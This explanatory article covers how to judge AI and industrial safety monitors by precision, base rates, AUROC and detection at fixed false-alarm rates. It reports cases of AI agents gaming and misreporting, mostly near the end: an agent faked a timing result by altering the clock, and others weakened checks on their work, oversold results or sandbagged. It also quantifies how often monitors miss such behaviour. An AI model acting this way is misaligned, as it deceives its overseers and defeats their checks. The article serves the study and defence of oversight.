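# Average or worst-case performance as the standard for accepting safety monitors

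## Safety monitors, their two kinds of error and the decision to accept one

A safety monitor is a person, program or model that watches another system and raises an alarm when it judges something harmful. Hospitals and chemical plants have relied on monitors for decades, and AI developers now use them on their own models. Engineers often add a monitor because they cannot prove that the watched system is safe. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) give this reason in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* for running a monitor alongside an industrial AI model.

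The monitor makes errors too, so somebody has to decide how good it must be before anyone relies on it. One standard is the average share of harmful cases it catches. Another is its performance on the cases it handles worst, which may also be the rarest and the most damaging. A monitor can do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

### Three examples

In intensive care, a bedside monitor tracks heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and other vital signs, and sounds an alarm when one stays outside its limits for a few seconds. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every such alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for a month. The default heart-rate limits were 50 and 130 beats a minute. The hospital had lowered the upper limit from the manufacturer's 150, making the alarm more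 sensitive.

An emergency shutdown system can act without human intervention. *Emergency shutdown system*, a glossary page from the British offshore-industry body Step Change in Safety, defines it as the automatic and manual actions that safely shut down equipment in a hazardous situation. On an offshore pipeline, the hazard may be excess pressure. *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the shutdown system the task of keeping pressure within safe operating limits when a fault could push it higher.

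The third monitor is an AI model. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files to carry out a user's task. In its "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, checks risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. In one example of an action the classifier should block, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

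### The four outcomes

A harmful case is an input, output or session that the monitor should flag. Every case is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked through a medical example that can supply the numbers. One reader rated CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of these patients, 51 had disease and 58 did not. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as an alarm, and disease counts as the harm, the outcomes are:

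| | Harmful (51) | Harmless (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (57) | 44 detections | 13 false alarms |
| No alarm (52) | 7 misses | 45 correct silences |

All the basic rates come from this table.

| Rate | Definition | In the CT example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful cases ÷ all cases | 51/109 = 47% |
| Detection rate (also sensitivity, recall or true positive rate) | detections ÷ harmful cases | 44/51 = 86% |
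| Miss rate (false negative rate) | misses ÷ harmful cases | 7/51 = 14% |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | false alarms ÷ harmless cases | 13/58 = 22% |
| Precision | detections ÷ all alarms | 44/57 = 77% |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. It is easily confused with precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post about monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning, shows algebraically that precision also depends on the base rate of harm. If harm becomes rarer and nothing else changes, precision falls while the detection rate stays the same.

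Measuring the two rates also requires different evidence. Drew and colleagues had four nurse scientists judge whether arrhythmia alarms were true or false. For an alarm reporting that the heart had stopped, the reviewers looked for a simultaneous drop in arterial pressure to near zero, or a record of cardiac arrest. They judged the alarm false if a heartbeat was visible on any of the seven ECG traces. These checks fill in the top row of the outcome table, which is enough to calculate precision, but measuring the miss rate would also require searching the hours when no alarm sounded.

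### Two errors with different costs

Process engineers use different names for the two errors. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes failures that can cause a "spurious trip", where the safety system shuts down a healthy plant, from dangerous failures, which can stop the system working when it is needed. The probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to a miss rate, is the chance that the system will not work when needed. It rises between tests because hidden faults accumulate until someone finds and repairs them. Engineers usually calculate its average over time, but if it rises steadily from zero, it reaches twice that average just before the next test.

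Which error matters more depends on the job. Kaakai and Raffi describe a monitor for a Renault factory, where an AI model helps inspect welds. The monitor flags photographs too blurred, too dark or too bright for the model to judge reliably. In an independent test on 11,000 images, it caught 90% of the images with vertical motion blur, at a precision of 68%, so about one alarm in three was false. It caught essentially all the images that were too bright, at a precision of 75%. Kaakai and Raffi want fewer false alarms in a later version, but they put detection first because passing a bad weld affects safety much more than querying a good one.

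A score that merges the two errors, such as the g-mean, can hide this difference. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. *CoT monitorability* compares a monitor that catches 64% of misbehaviour and raises no false alarms with one that catches 80% and has a false-alarm rate of 20%. Both have a g-mean of 0.8, but the first misses 36% of the misbehaviour and the second misses 20%.

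### The alarm threshold and the ROC curve

Many monitors produce a score for each case, and the alarm threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases and flags more harmless ones. The CT ratings show the exchange:

| Ratings that count as an alarm | Detections (of 51) | Misses | False alarms (of 58) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
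|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 33 | 18 | 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 4 and 5 | 44 | 7 | 13 | 86% | 22% |
| 3 to 5 | 46 | 5 | 19 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 to 5 | 48 | 3 | 25 | 94% | 43% |

Further down the table, each extra detection comes with more false alarms. Moving from the first row to the second adds 11 detections and 11 false alarms. Each later step adds only two detections and six false alarms. The reader rated three of the diseased patients "definitely normal", so the only threshold that catches them is one that flags everybody.

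The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the monitor's threshold changes. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A monitor that scores at random follows the diagonal between these corners, and a better one bends towards the corner with full detection and no false alarms.

The area under this curve, the AUROC, has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a paper on monitors that read the internal activations of language models, writes it as

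AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the CT example there are 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Give each pair one point if the diseased patient has the higher rating and half a point for a tie, and the total is 2,642. Dividing by 2,958 gives an AUROC of 0.893. The figure covers every possible threshold, whereas an operator, as Gao points out, has to run the monitor at one of them.

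Claude Code's classifier, which works in two stages, shows the same trade-off between errors. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite a bit higher or lower.

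### A running example

Suppose a company's AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in 100,000, or 0.001%. A monitor reads every session. It catches 95% of the harmful sessions, so its miss rate is 5%, and it flags 1% of the harmless ones. Later calculations use these same invented figures.

The rates in this example are per session. A monitor that checks an agent step by step has many chances to raise a false alarm in one session. Gao gives the chance of at least one false alarm as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the false-alarm rate of each check and the n checks are independent. With ten checks at 5% each, that comes to 40%. To stay at 1% per session over 20 independent checks, the company's monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per check. Real checks within one session are unlikely to be fully independent, so the exact figure will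 differ, but per-check and per-session rates are not directly comparable.

### What it means to accept a monitor

An operator can accept a monitor in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the operator deploys it and leaves every other safeguard in place. A poor monitor then wastes time and may distract people, but the other safeguards still work. In the stronger sense, the operator relaxes another safeguard because the monitor is there, so each miss may be a harm that the old safeguard would have stopped. An acceptance threshold is the measured performance that a monitor must reach before anyone may rely on it, and it matters most in the stronger case.

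The British process-safety guidance *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from HSE, sorts safety alarms by how much risk reduction the plant claims for them. One class covers claims of up to a factor of 10, which means the alarm has at least a one in ten chance of failing when it is needed. Above that factor, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system and a separate standard applies. Even a perfect sensor would not justify the claim by itself, because the claim covers the whole chain, including the operator who has to respond.

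Claude Code's default safeguard was human approval of each command and file change. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option, it wrote that whether the classifier's 17% miss rate was acceptable depended on the alternative. The classifier was a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully read each request.

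In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, on the grounds that most people do not read permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The gap is large, but the testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic accepted the classifier for ordinary work on the basis of its average catch rate, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

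The dispute is about whether to accept a monitor based on its average performance. An average detection rate measures how often the monitor works over a chosen mix of harmful cases, so it can change with the mix. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the two-stage classifier missed 17% of the 52 real overreaching actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Pooling the two sets gives a miss rate of about 6%, while weighting them equally gives about 11% from the same errors. If the mix matches real use, the average does predict how many harmful cases will get through in the long run, which is a strong reason to care about it. But the average can be the same whether the misses are spread evenly or concentrated in one kind of case. Tail measures therefore cover only the worst part of the distribution of cases or losses, where the monitor is weakest or its misses do the most harm.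 Gao draws the same distinction for false alarms, because the rate in the worst-affected group can exceed a limit set on the overall rate.

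## Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

The company's monitor in the running example catches 95% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. The company has 999,990 harmless sessions and 10 harmful ones a day. The monitor therefore raises about 10,000 false alarms and 9.5 real ones a day, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 is real.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gets from the detection rate to precision. Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. A random session is both harmful and flagged with probability πd, and both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − π)f. Every alarm is one or the other, so

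precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With the company's figures, this is 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.0099999), or just under 0.1%.

The ratio of real to false alarms is simpler:

real alarms ÷ false alarms = π/(1 − π) × d/f.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on the monitor only through d/f, the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate, which is 95 here. An alarm makes harm about 95 times as likely, but that only raises its probability from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,050.

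Better detection hardly helps. If the monitor caught every harmful session, one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate does far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the company's monitor achieves. Even the table's figures are too favorable, because they hold detection at 95% throughout. On a real monitor, raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms would also lose some detections.

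### The misses, and why accuracy hides them

The monitor misses one harmful session every two days on average, or about 180 a year. It does nothing to stop the harm in these sessions, which are easy to overlook beside 3.65 million false alarms.

An unflagged session is very unlikely to be harmful, mostly because harm is rare to begin with. About one unflagged session in two million is harmful, and without the monitor the figure would be one in 100,000.

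Accuracy, the share of all sessions that a monitor classifies correctly, is even less useful. A monitor that never raises an alarm correctly classifies all 999,990 harmless sessions, so it is 99.999% accurate. The company's monitor is only 99.0% accurate because of its false alarms, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that never raises an alarm.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

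An intrusion detection system searches a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, contrary to earlier thinking, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging what a positive test means.

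The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Each day the site produces 1,000,000 audit records and has two attempted intrusions. Each attempt leaves traces in 10 records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records.

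At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real with perfect detection and 58% if the system detected only 70% of intrusions, so the large drop in detection makes little difference. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson grouped each day's records into 100,000 events of 10 records each, so the higher rate would produce 100 false alarms a day, compared with two real ones.

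Axelsson then compared the 1-in-100,000 requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate in this argument was an educated guess, but even if it were wrong by a factor of two or three, false alarms would still be the main problem. A more serious limitation for anyone deciding whether to accept a monitor is that the model treats all intrusions as equally easy to detect, so it can show how many alarms will be false but not which intrusions the system will miss.

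### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) did a similar calculation for lie-detector tests of government employees. It imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. The examiners could set the threshold to catch most of the spies, or to spare most of the loyal staff:

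| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

The strict threshold has ten times the precision and much higher accuracy, but it lets eight of the ten spies through. Passing everyone without a test would be even more accurate, at 99.9%. So a buyer who asks only for fewer false alarms can end up with a monitor that misses most of the harm.

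The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. It acknowledged that the test might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but warned that overconfidence in it could lead agencies to relax their other security measures, which would make missed spies a bigger problem.

A test with low precision can still be useful if a more accurate test can check its positive results. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests for this reason. The polygraph had no such follow-up, but AI monitors can have one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automated layers before any human response.

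Suppose the company added a second check that kept 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. Its reviewers would then see about 9 real alarms and 100 false ones a day, so about one in 12 would be real. But misses would double, to about one a day. These figures assume that the two checks make independent errors. The second model may well flag the same harmless sessions as the first, so the improvement could be smaller.

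### How rare harm is among AI agents

The base rate of harm from AI agents depends heavily on the type of harm and the group of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. The judge looked for "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission, and "overselling", where it misleads the user about how well the work went. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

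| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the public dataset came from one user's sessions, possibly because those sessions had explicit review rules for the agents to break.

These rates are far higher than the one in 100,000 of the running example. At a base rate of 1.9%, about 65% of the alarms from the company's monitor would be real, but at 0.1%, only about 9% would be. Most of this monitor's alarms are false when the base rate is below about 1%. False alarms may therefore be manageable for common misbehaviour like careless overselling, but they are a much bigger problem for the rare and serious cases that are often the reason for having a monitor.

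False positives also make a low base rate hard to measure. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions, the measured rate of misbehavior would be about 1% even if no agent had misbehaved. Zhang designed the judging procedure to avoid false positives in severe cases, and the near-zero rates in Transluce's own sessions suggest that it produced few false positives in those sessions.

### Why precision on a test set does not carry over

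Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from monitors that classify an agent's session as safe or unsafe based on its record. Of these alarms, 239 were for safe sessions. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across four pairings of a monitor with a test set.

The monitors' own scores were little help in finding the false alarms. Yan and colleagues found that 50 of the 104 alarms with the lowest risk scores were false, compared with about 49 expected in a random selection of the same size. When they selected 104 alarms using their own ranking method, 65 were false.

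Having about half the alarms false is bad, but far better than 1,049 in 1,050, because test sets contain much more harm than ordinary use. One of the two sets, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), has 503 safe sessions and 497 unsafe ones. It is designed to test monitors, not to measure how often deployed agents misbehave. If a monitor raised alarms at random on such a set, about half would be false. Granite Guardian, one of the monitors in the audit, raised 76 alarms on ATBench, of which 44 were false. If the audited portion had the same even split, its alarms were slightly worse than random. On another test set, only 425 of Granite Guardian's 1,627 alarms (26%) were false, but both the amount of harm and the kinds of case could differ between the sets.

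Bayes' formula can adjust a monitor's precision for how common harm is. In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe sessions with a precision of 68.5%. The test set had 497 unsafe sessions and 503 safe ones, so GPT-5.4 must have raised about 199 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 40%. If only 1% of sessions were unsafe, its precision would fall to about 2%. At the company's base rate, only about one alarm in 45,000 would be real.

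This correction is rare in published evaluations. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of monitors for AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own monitors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. These rates give a precision of about 80% on its test set, which was roughly half harmful. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 7.6%, with 12 false alarms for every real one.

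Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. At the 2% attack rate, this monitor's precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary ones and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. So correcting for the base rate is not enough if the harmless sessions in the test are easier than the ones in real use.

### When the base rate is unknown

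All these calculations need a base rate, and often nobody knows it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misbehaviour, assumes 8%, the rate of malicious user requests, which it treats as the closest stand-in for the rate of bad behaviour by models. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark on catching rogue agents, treats 8.1% as realistic. Its best monitor catches 95.4% of rogue behaviour and has a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. At a base rate of 8.1%, 60% of that monitor's alarms would be real. At the company's base rate, about one in 5,900 would be real.

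The base rate can also jump. A new version of the agent may misbehave more often, or attackers may find a trick that works and use it repeatedly. Suppose the company has 100 harmful sessions a day instead of 10, while the monitor's two rates stay the same:

| | 10 harmful sessions a day | 100 harmful sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real alarms a day | 9.5 | 95 |
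| Precision | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 106 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Misses a day | 0.5 | 5 |

A tenfold error in the base rate changes precision almost tenfold but does not change the miss rate, which is a good reason not to set an acceptance threshold on precision alone. The number of false alarms also hardly changes, so the company can estimate the reviewers' workload without knowing how much harm there is. Partly for this reason, many evaluators fix a low false-alarm rate and report the detection rate at that rate.

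The base rate of harm does not affect which of two monitors has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI tools that check citations, found that about 24 of every 25 alarms from the model GPT-5.1 were false at a base rate of 2%. The tools' detection and false-alarm rates do not depend on the base rate, so a tool with higher precision than another at 2% also has higher precision at 0.2%. The choice between them can still change, because the same miss rate lets through ten times as much harm when harm is ten times as common.

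The steady miss rate in the table depends on the extra harmful sessions resembling the old ones. If the base rate jumps because attackers have found a new method, the monitor may catch a much smaller share of the extra sessions. Axelsson described an evaluation of intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. In the company's case, if all 90 extra sessions used a method that the monitor catches only half the time, it would miss about 45 of them a day, and its overall miss rate would rise from 5% to about 46%.

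## Detection measured at a fixed rate of false alarms

An operator often knows how many false alarms its reviewers can handle, even if it doesn't know how common harm is. It can therefore set each candidate monitor's alarm threshold so that the monitor flags no more than a fixed share of harmless cases, then compare the share of harmful cases each one flags. That second share is the monitor's detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

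Suppose the company in the running example has enough reviewers to read 100 false alarms a day. This is its false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms reviewers can handle in a given time. With 999,990 harmless sessions a day, that budget allows a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The company would run each monitor on a large set of harmless sessions, find the score that only 0.01% of them exceed, and then measure what share of harmful sessions score above it. That share is the height of the ROC curve at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The company's current monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the company can't tell from that figure what the monitor would catch at 0.01%.

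Sometimes no threshold gives exactly the chosen rate. In the CT example, counting only ratings of 5 as alarms gives a false-alarm rate of 3%, and adding the 4s raises it to 22%. With a limit of 10%, the hospital could flag all the 5s and a random 35% of the 4s, which would catch 72% of the diseased patients on average. If it didn't want to select patients at random, it could flag only the 5s, which would catch 65%.

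### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The idea of limiting one error and then minimising the other comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1933. Their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best possible monitor at any given false-alarm rate. That monitor ranks cases by the likelihood ratio,

Λ(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless),

which is how much more often evidence x turns up in harmful cases than in harmless ones. It flags the cases with the highest ratios first and stops when it reaches the permitted false-alarm rate.

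Flagging any kind of case adds some detections and uses up some of the false-alarm budget. The likelihood ratio is the amount of detection gained for each unit of budget, so the best policy is to buy the cheapest detections first. The CT ratings show the prices:

| Rating | Share of diseased patients | Share of healthy patients | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 3% | 18.8 |
| 4 | 22% | 19% | 1.1 |
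| 3 | 4% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 6% | 57% | 0.1 |

The ratio never rises as the rating falls, so the reader's order is the best one for this evidence. If the 3s had a higher ratio than the 4s, the hospital could catch more disease at the same false-alarm rate by flagging the 3s before the 4s.

Nobody knows the two probability distributions exactly, so real monitors can only approximate the rule. The rule also depends on the mix of harmful cases. If attackers switch to a new method, p(x | harmful) changes, and the best ranking may change too. Fixing the false-alarm rate determines the threshold, but the detection rate at that threshold is still an average over harmful cases.

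### How a higher AUROC can mean fewer detections

Imagine two monitors with simple ROC curves. Monitor A's curve climbs to 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%, then runs straight to the corner where the monitor flags everything. Monitor B's curve reaches only 20% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 90% at 10%, and then runs straight to the same corner. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

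| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.845 | 0.906 |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 70% | 20% |
| Detection at 10% false alarms | 73% | 90% |
| Partial AUROC up to 1% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Partial AUROC up to 10% | 0.68 | 0.51 |

A buyer who went by AUROC would choose B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each monitor would give the company about 10,000 false alarms a day, but A would catch seven of the ten harmful sessions and B only two. B has the higher AUROC because it catches more harmful sessions at every false-alarm rate above 8%, which is 92% of the range that AUROC covers.

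Partial AUROC, in the last two rows, is the area under only the left-hand part of the curve. If d(u) is the detection rate at false-alarm rate u, and α is the highest false-alarm rate of interest, then

partial AUROC = (1/α) ∫₀^α d(u) du.

Some people leave out the division by α, but it makes the partial AUROC equal to the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from zero to α. This average is less sensitive to the exact position of the threshold than the detection rate at a single point. Because it is still an average, it can also give the wrong monitor the higher score. A has the higher partial AUROC up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, yet an operator who ran the monitors at 10% would catch more with B.

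AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In a well-known 2009 objection, the statistician David Hand showed that this averaging amounts to an assumption about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and that the assumption depends on each monitor's own scores. AUROC therefore evaluates two monitors on the same job under different assumptions, even when a miss is equally bad, relative to a false alarm, for both.

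AUROC is useful for comparing early designs before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it is the wrong measure for deciding whether to accept a monitor. It draws on every case in the test, so it is steadier than a detection rate that depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases. AUROC and a fixed-rate measure can rank two monitors differently only if the monitors' curves cross.

A good AUROC can also come from alarms that arrive too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a paper on alarms for language-model failures, cites work by Kamran and colleagues on the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. The model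 may partly have been reacting to the clinicians' suspicions. Measuring detection at a fixed false-alarm rate would have the same problem unless evaluators counted only the alarms that came in time to help.

### The same dispute about privacy attacks

Researchers who study the privacy of AI models had a similar argument about averages. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as someone's medical file, was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that most researchers judged these attacks by accuracy or AUROC, and wanted them judged by the detection rate (here, the share of training records correctly identified) at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, as is common in computer security.

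One example from Carlini and colleagues is a simple attack based on loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a given record. Models usually have lower loss on records they trained on, so the attack guesses that any record with a low enough loss was in the training data. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 out. The attack correctly identified whether a picture was in the training data 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

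But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified none of the training pictures. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Its success came from recognising pictures that the model had not trained on, and all of the 1% with the highest loss were outside the training set. That is of little use to someone trying to find out which pictures were in the training set. An older attack with an accuracy of only 53.5% did better at low false-alarm rates.

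Carlini and colleagues also compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Their average accuracy is identical, but the first completely exposes some people, while the second is practically useless. The first has an AUROC of only about 0.51.

The argument applies only partly to safety monitors. False alarms are a serious problem for both privacy attacks and monitors, so it makes sense to look at the left-hand end of the ROC curve, where false alarms are rare. But a privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with confidence. A monitor that catches 0.1% of harmful cases with confidence and guesses at the rest is a bad monitor, because an operator who relies on it needs it to be right about nearly all cases.

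Carlini and colleagues preferred detection and false-alarm rates to precision because they don't depend on how many candidates are members of the training set, which is often unknown. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, treated that as a weakness. Most people are not in any given training set, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can produce many false claims of membership. They therefore also required an attack to have a precision of at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members, a share they considered generous to the attacker.

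By the Bayes calculation in the previous section, the detection rate must therefore be at least 171 times the false-alarm rate. An attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have to find at least 17% of the members. At the company's base rate of one in 100,000, 95% precision would require a ratio of about 1.9 million.

A 95% precision requirement is very demanding for a safety monitor. Jebreel and colleagues chose it so that an exposed person could not plausibly deny being in the data, whereas a monitor's alarm may only send a session to a reviewer. But they are right that calling a false-alarm rate "low" means little without the underlying numbers. The company avoids this problem by calculating its rate from the number of false alarms it can handle, though it still can't tell how many of its alarms will be real.

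### G-mean squared

Some researchers prefer a single score that does not depend on the base rate or require anyone to pick a false-alarm rate. One is g-mean squared, which Guan and colleagues (2025) used for monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning. In its basic form it is the g-mean without the square root:

g-mean² = d × (1 − f),

where d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The base rate does not enter, because d uses only harmful cases and f only harmless ones. The score also gives no credit to a monitor that flags everything or nothing, since one of the two factors is then zero.

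The formula treats the two errors identically, however. Swap the detection rate with the share of harmless cases left alone, and the product is the same. The company's monitor, with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, scores 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. A monitor with 99% detection and 5% false alarms scores 0.99 × 0.95, exactly the same:

| | 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 99% detection, 5% false alarms |
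|---|---|---|
| g-mean² | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Misses a day | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| False alarms a day | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Moving from the first monitor to the second would prevent two misses every five days but add 200,000 false alarms. That might be worthwhile if a miss could kill someone, and absurd if a miss meant a badly formatted file. The monitors' equal scores don't show which is better here, because the score ignores both how much each kind of error matters and the number of sessions.

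G-mean squared makes more sense for research comparisons, where its equal weights matter less because nobody is deciding whether to rely on the monitor. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained models to reason more briefly and used a version of the score to test whether a monitor could still tell from the reasoning when a hint had changed a model's answer. It mostly could, except when the training had shortened the reasoning very heavily. They adjusted the detection rate because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons.

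### AI monitors at a 5% false-alarm rate

Several recent tests measured both AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate for the same AI monitors, and the detection rate is usually much less impressive. Gao decided in advance that a useful monitor must catch at least 80% of harmful cases at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. On one dataset, a monitor that combined a model's internal activations with its observable behaviour had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of harmful cases at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. On another dataset, its AUROC was 0.935, and it caught 72% and 78%. The monitor did better than those without the activations, but failed the requirement on both datasets.

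METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to test monitors on agents that undermine the evaluation they are taking. MALT has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR looked mainly for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. METR tested its monitors on these reviewed transcripts.

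The monitors were language models that read a transcript in chunks and gave it a score from 0 to 10. The best had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.91 still missed more than one in five sandbagging cases.

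Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead changed the clock so that the program appeared to take a thousandth of the real time. The agent described the change as a trick in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. No useful threshold could catch this case, because a threshold low enough to flag a score of 0 would flag every transcript.

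The monitors also gave few scores between the extremes, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from. METR thought better prompts and stronger models would help with both problems.

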